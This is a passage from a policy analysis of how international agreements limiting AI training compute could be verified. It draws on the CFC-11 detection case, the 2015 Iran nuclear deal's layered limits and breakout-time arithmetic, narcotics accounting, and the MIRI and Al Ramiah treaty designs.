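A hidden data center would change national electricity use too little to be detected. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 100 megawatts. China uses roughly 10 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of more than 1,100 gigawatts, so the site would add less than 0.01% to national demand, far less than a hot afternoon does. By comparison, illegal production raised global CFC-11 emissions by a quarter.

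Records from a single substation would reveal more, just as the measurements at Gosan did about the foam factories. But monitors who go through them would be searching for sites rather than measuring an outcome.

Unusual cyberattacks or scientific discoveries could also reveal an undeclared model. They are the nearest thing to a direct measurement of what the Parties fear, though a cyberattack is itself a harm. Investigators would also have to show that a skilled team with a lawful model could not have done the same, and there is no baseline for judging that.

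### Detection after the harm

The main objection to outcome-based verification for AI is that the evidence could come too late. The Montreal Protocol could survive six years of cheating on CFC-11 because each tonne does very little damage, the harm built up slowly and the ozone layer can still recover. The Parties to an AI treaty may fear that a single model could cause a catastrophe, and they would have evidence of what it can do only once it existed. By then its developer may have copied or used it, and closing the data centre would not undo that.

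Negotiators could allow for slow detection by setting the limit well below the level they consider dangerous. By the earlier estimate for computation and methods combined, a violator that carried on at the normal pace would advance about 15-fold a year. A fourfold margin would therefore be just about enough if monitors took six months to notice a breach. If they took five years, as the CFC-11 researchers did, the margin would have to be about 760,000-fold, which would make the limit too low for any useful treaty. A violator with plenty of chips could also start a very large run immediately instead of growing gradually.

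The CFC-11 case only partly supports the usual reply that early signs of cheating can still deter it. The argument is that a government that expects others to notice its progress may decide a secret AI project is not worth the risk, and one that has already started may stop before it builds anything dangerous. In the CFC-11 case, exposure seems to have ended most of the cheating. According to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*, the scientific studies and the factory investigations led to the Chinese crackdown. But the monitoring stations had been publishing data for decades, and this did not stop the factories from starting to cheat.

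The owners of small foam factories may never have heard of the stations, while a government planning a secret AI project would presumably think harder about being caught. But Beijing gave up very little when it closed the plants, because they were breaking Chinese law and other chemicals could do the same job. If a state's own AI project broke the treaty, the evidence would go to the government that had ordered the breach, which might respond by hiding the project better.

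How much late detection matters depends on the treaty's purpose. If the Parties want to slow the general growth of AI, a breach does its harm gradually, much as the illegal CFC-11 did, and evidence that arrives a year late is still useful. If they want to prevent a particular training run, they need inspectors or sensors that can detect it while it is under way. Tests of released models could then help decide where to send inspectors.

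## Agreements that limit several stages at once

Each limit examined so far leaves a gap that another could cover. A production cap does not affect existing chips, a limit on installed chips does not restrict what they compute, and a limit on use does little to slow breakout. Negotiators could therefore set limits at several stages, as governments did in their 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

### The Iran deal, stage by stage

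To make a uranium bomb, a country turns ore into a gas and spins it in centrifuges. This raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, from about 0.7% in natural uranium to about 90%. Fuel for most power stations contains 3% to 5%. The same centrifuges can make both fuel and weapon material, much as the same chips can train both harmless and forbidden models.

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU to accept restrictions on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The terms below come from *Annex I*, the list of Iran's nuclear commitments on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

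| Stage | Limit or check | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore concentrate | Inspectors follow all of it to the conversion plant | 25 |
| Centrifuge parts | Inspectors count and monitor all rotor tubes and bellows | 20 |
| Centrifuge manufacture | No new IR-1s (the oldest type) while more than 500 spares remain | 10 |
| Working centrifuges | At most 5,060, all IR-1s | 10 |
| Surplus centrifuges | Storage under continuous monitoring | 15 |
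| Enrichment level | At most 3.67% | 15 |
| Stock of enriched uranium | At most 300 kg of gas | 15 |

Iran could mine any amount of uranium ore if inspectors could account for it. The rule on manufacturing centrifuges mainly supported the cap on working ones. Iran had to replace broken machines from storage and could build new IR-1 centrifuges only as needed to keep 500 in reserve. It also had to buy nuclear equipment through a monitored channel, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

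### How much time each limit bought

In the nuclear field, breakout time usually means the time a country needs to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the bomb takes several more months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. When the talks began, Iran's breakout time was a matter of weeks, and the American negotiators had instructions to lengthen it to a year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The think tank JINSA (2022) regards anything under two months as dangerous, because the United States and its partners might not detect an attempt and respond in time.

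The time depends on how much enrichment remains to be done and how fast the machines can do it:

breakout time = enrichment work remaining ÷ (number of centrifuges × work each does in a year)

An IR-1 centrifuge does about one unit of enrichment work a year, according to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*. By the standard enrichment formula, making 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium takes about 4,300 units from natural uranium, but only about 1,300 from uranium already enriched to 3.67%. The table applies these figures to different combinations of limits.

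| Centrifuges | Enriched uranium gas in stock | Time to make material for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 1,100 kg at 3.67% | 1 month |
| 5,060 | 1,100 kg at 3.67% | 3 months |
| 15,000 | 300 kg at 3.67% | 3 months |
| 5,060 | 300 kg at 3.67% | 8 months |
| 5,060 | 300 kg at 20% | 2 to 3 weeks |

The official estimate for the deal's own terms was a year rather than eight months, probably because real IR-1s performed below their rating and Iran would have needed time to rearrange its plant. The exact figures matter less than how the caps combine. Either the centrifuge cap or the stock cap alone adds about two months, while both together add seven, because the centrifuge cap slows enrichment and the stock cap increases the amount of enrichment left to do.

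The last row shows why the deal also needed a limit on enrichment level. Three hundred kilograms of gas at 3.67% holds only a third of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb, but the same weight at 20% holds more than enough. Limiting only the weight of the stockpile would have failed in the same way as a cap on the number of chips that ignores their speed.

Other analysts' estimates show the same sensitivity. The Belfer Center calculated that reinstalling all 15,000 IR-1s would cut breakout time to three months or less, and that letting the uranium stock grow by about 100 kg a month would soon cut it to six months. Because Iran kept its surplus machines, critics thought it absurd to assume they would stay in storage during a breakout. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* accepts that Iran would use them, but notes that installing and balancing thousands of centrifuges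 takes considerable time.

### Secret plants

The caps applied to plants inspectors knew about. American intelligence agencies thought that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely use secret plants. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), written before the final deal, argued that undeclared centrifuges would make the official breakout figure meaningless, and that there was little sign American negotiators were demanding inspections strict enough to rule them out.

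A thousand hidden IR-1 centrifuges, added to the 5,060 the deal allowed, would have shortened the breakout time only from one year to about ten months. To guard against a larger secret plant, the deal relied on checks further up the supply chain. Such a plant would need both rotors and uranium, so Iran would have had to evade the separate counts of each as well as hide the building.

The rotor count, however, began with an inventory that Iran supplied. Inspectors could check and number every rotor on the list, but they could not count rotors that Iran had made earlier and left off. They could ask to visit a suspicious site, and if Iran objected, five of the deal's eight participants could decide what Iran had to do. The Western participants had five votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a visit even if they voted together. The process could take 24 days.

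### After the American withdrawal

President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them one at a time, starting with the limit on its stock of enriched uranium. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, by Albright and Burkhard, put the breakout time at 3.8 months in late February 2020. By then Iran had about five times the permitted amount of enriched uranium but had reinstalled few of its stored centrifuges, so exceeding one limit had removed most of the one-year breakout time under the deal.

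In 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring and began enriching to 60%. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lost track of centrifuge production and ore at the same time, because access to both had depended on Iran's consent. When Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the stock's size or location.

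Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have never seen it. The agency does not know the plant's exact location, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

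The layered limits worked against cheating, but no arrangement of limits could have preserved the deal once one side withdrew and stopped providing what it had promised in return. The limits still gave other governments time to respond and, until 2021, a clear view of what Iran was doing.

### Balancing the books on narcotics

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs covers several stages through accounting. Each year governments estimate how much morphine, codeine and similar drugs they will need for patients, for making other drugs and for stocks. The International Narcotics Control Board, a body of independent experts, examines the estimates and sets them for countries that send none. Governments later report how much they made, traded, used and held.

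The convention limits each country's supply by a balance:

manufacture + imports ≤ medical and scientific use + use in making other drugs + exports + permitted additions to stock

Suppose a country makes 80 kg of morphine and imports 60 kg. It supplies 100 kg to hospitals and pharmacies, turns 10 kg into other drugs, exports 15 kg and adds 5 kg to its stock. That accounts for 130 of the 140 kg, and the Board deducts the other 10 kg from what the country may make or import the next year. If a country's imports exceed its estimate, the Board can notify exporters of this, and they must then stop shipping to it except in special cases.

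The Board can also compare the two countries' records of each shipment. If an exporter reports sending 60 kg and the importer reports receiving 45 kg, somebody may have diverted the rest, though it may instead have arrived in January, after the reporting year ended. Exporters must have an import permit from the receiving government before they ship, which helps prevent diversion.

The American drug quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues take as a model for chips help the United States stay within these estimates. A similar balance for chips would compare production and imports with exports, retirements and additions to stock. A permit rule would suit the small number of chip manufacturers. But the system works best for drugs that enter lawful trade, because secret opioid laboratories don't file reports, and hidden data centres wouldn't either.

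### The MIRI draft

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025 is the most complete attempt to cover all the stages for AI. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task.

| Article | Stage | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Training | Approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP; ban above 10^24, or above 10^23 for further training of older models |
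| V | Installed chips | Parties declare clusters above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and update the register every 90 days |
| VI | Production | Inspectors track new chips from factory to declared site; untracked production stops; an annual limit is optional |
| VII | Use | Inspectors, cameras and sensors at declared sites; chips go off if checks are inadequate |

Of these, only the training thresholds are fixed caps. A Party could own any number of chips if it declared them. A council whose first members would be the United States and China would set the annual production limit. Most of the rules on chips exist to make the training limits enforceable.

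A permitted run above 10^22 FLOP can start only after an American and a Chinese inspector have both approved it at the site. That threshold is low enough to cover a fairly modest university project. The developer must also show officials its code and data and use only methods on an approved list.

A group of chips counts as a cluster if it exceeds either the speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. Each test covers some groups that the other would miss. Ten H200s, for example, are only as fast as ten H100s, but they count because each has 141 gigabytes of memory. Parties would also have to move smaller clusters into larger monitored sites if inspectors could not cover them all. Owners could still use their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do.

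Because training methods keep improving, the draft also restricts research on more efficient training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that if methods improve threefold a year, the smallest clusters that inspectors monitor would have to be a third as large each year to give the same protection. They add that progress can come suddenly, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave about two years' worth of gains at once.

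### Why the drafters include old chips and allow new ones

Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips should be tracked even if new production soon dwarfs them, because "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", not from their share of the total. A million untracked H100s could train the same model whether they were 5% of a stock of 20 million or 1% of a stock of 100 million. The drafters also doubt that anyone would trust voluntary declarations, since the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. And inspectors need to know where a chip is before they can check its use, because an owner can refuse to install monitoring software.

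They would allow production because new chips would be useful for permitted work and inspectors could track them. Access to chips would also give countries a reason to join, since Parties would by default refuse to sell chips to outsiders.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving existing chips in place shortens breakout time. A country could start a forbidden run within days, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild if the Parties destroyed existing chips and closed the factories. They rely on close monitoring and on the chips being in known places, where other states could disable them.

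The optional production limit would make up little of the difference. Suppose a Party has 20 million H100-equivalents and can link a tenth of them for one run. At 40% utilisation, it would reach 10^27 FLOP in about two weeks, or about a month if a production limit had kept its stock to half that size. To get the one-year breakout time that the Americans wanted from Iran, the Parties would have to reduce the stock to about 800,000 H100-equivalents.

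Existing models make this worse because much of the work is already done, as it was for Iran with its stock of enriched uranium. Iran shipped most of that stock abroad, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Al Ramiah and colleagues' design

Al Ramiah and colleagues also want to prevent training runs above a threshold, and they suggest 10^25 FLOP as a possible starting point. Their ten mechanisms fall into three groups. Technical controls would stop a chip once it used up its allowance or limit its connections to other chips. Tracing would cover chip-making equipment, finished chips and the customers of cloud companies. Regulation would set production quotas and restrict exports.

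Production quotas play a much larger part here than in the MIRI draft. Enforcement would also depend more on suppliers and on the chips themselves. MIRI's drafters rely more on inspectors because they think owners could defeat today's on-chip security.

The two designs also start at different points in a chip's life. Al Ramiah and colleagues would register each chip when it leaves the factory, which works well for new chips but leaves out those already sold. They suggest adding tamper-proof modules to existing chips, but somebody would have to find those chips first. They set no deadline for declaring existing chips, while the MIRI draft sets one of 120 days.

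Much of the technology is also unfinished. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a licensing system based on chip software could be ready within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. They warn that developers could evade a cap on each chip by splitting a run into smaller jobs, and could evade limits on connections by using training methods that need about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

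### What other proposals include

In their July 2026 survey of eight proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten find production caps only in these two. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, six include short-notice inspections, and five would limit the connections between chips. Only the MIRI draft would gather chips into monitored facilities.

These counts do not show that most researchers reject production caps. Four of the eight papers study how to verify an agreement, so there was little reason for them to include a cap of their own. Some of the papers also share authors, since Scher is the lead author of two and Koopmanschap co-wrote Al Ramiah and colleagues' paper. The survey also gives MIRI's optional limit the same mark as the quotas in the other design.

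The survey also understates some proposals. Its tables list no register of chip locations for Al Ramiah and colleagues, although their paper describes one that would track each chip as it changes owners. The tables also list no methods for finding hidden data centres, which is nearly right, since the paper mentions satellites and electricity monitoring only in passing.

### Do the limits reinforce one another?

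Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their three groups of mechanisms to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if one is removed. This is a strange argument for layers, because it means each layer adds another way for the treaty to fail. Suppose three independent safeguards each work 80% of the time. A treaty that needs all three works 51% of the time, while a treaty that needs any one of them works more than 99% of the time.

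Some combinations of limits do provide backup. For example, a limit on the size of each site would reduce the damage from a poor check on compute use. Suppose an operator can hide 6% of its chips' work from the sensors, roughly the share that the power experiments could not rule out. A site with 200,000 H100s could then complete a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP in two and a half days. A site with 10,000 would need seven weeks, which gives inspectors more time to catch the run by other means. MIRI's draft agreement would instead gather chips into larger sites, though that makes the chips easier to guard.

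A production cap similarly makes errors in chip tracking matter less, even though it doesn't improve the tracking. If 1% of new chips go missing and factories make 23 million H100-equivalents a year, smugglers gain 230,000. Under a cap of 4 million, the same loss rate gives them 40,000. This seems a better argument for a production cap than the small amount of breakout time it would add.

Checks stop backing each other up when they depend on the same declaration. If a government hid 50,000 chips before the MIRI treaty took effect, they would not be on the register, so no inspector would check their use and nobody would report their training runs. Production monitors would miss them too, because the factory made them before monitoring began. One false declaration would defeat four articles, as an incomplete list of rotors could have done in Iran. If there is a 10% chance of such a declaration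 in the earlier example, three safeguards, any one of which would be enough, work only 89% of the time, and adding a fourth hardly helps.

To protect against this, the Parties need evidence that does not come from the suspected Party, such as old sales records, satellite images and whistleblower reports. They also need the right to follow up on that evidence. Under the MIRI draft, the council must approve inspections of suspicious sites by consensus, so either the United States or China could apparently block a visit to its own territory. The Iran deal was stronger on this point, although a refusal under the MIRI draft would at least give the other side some information.

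### What the extra layers cost

The IAEA monitors just over 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras. At least 10,000 data centres can hold 100 or more H100-equivalents, and the MIRI threshold is much lower than 100. Unless chips were moved into fewer sites, inspectors would have more than 14 times as many places to watch, and they would be looking for misuse that a change of software can start or stop.

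These measures also burden different people. Factory tracking affects a few companies, a production cap raises prices for everyone, and checks on use could expose private and military work. The draft allows lighter inspection at sensitive sites, which would make the agreement easier for governments to accept but also give them an obvious place to cheat.

Research limits would apply even to people who own no chips. Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about restricting research, but they see no other way to keep the hardware limits effective for decades. Their plan therefore has the broadest coverage but is also the most politically difficult, and they do not expect governments to accept it soon. They suggest introducing it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. That would be easier to negotiate, but they acknowledge that a slower start would give governments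 more time to hide chips.
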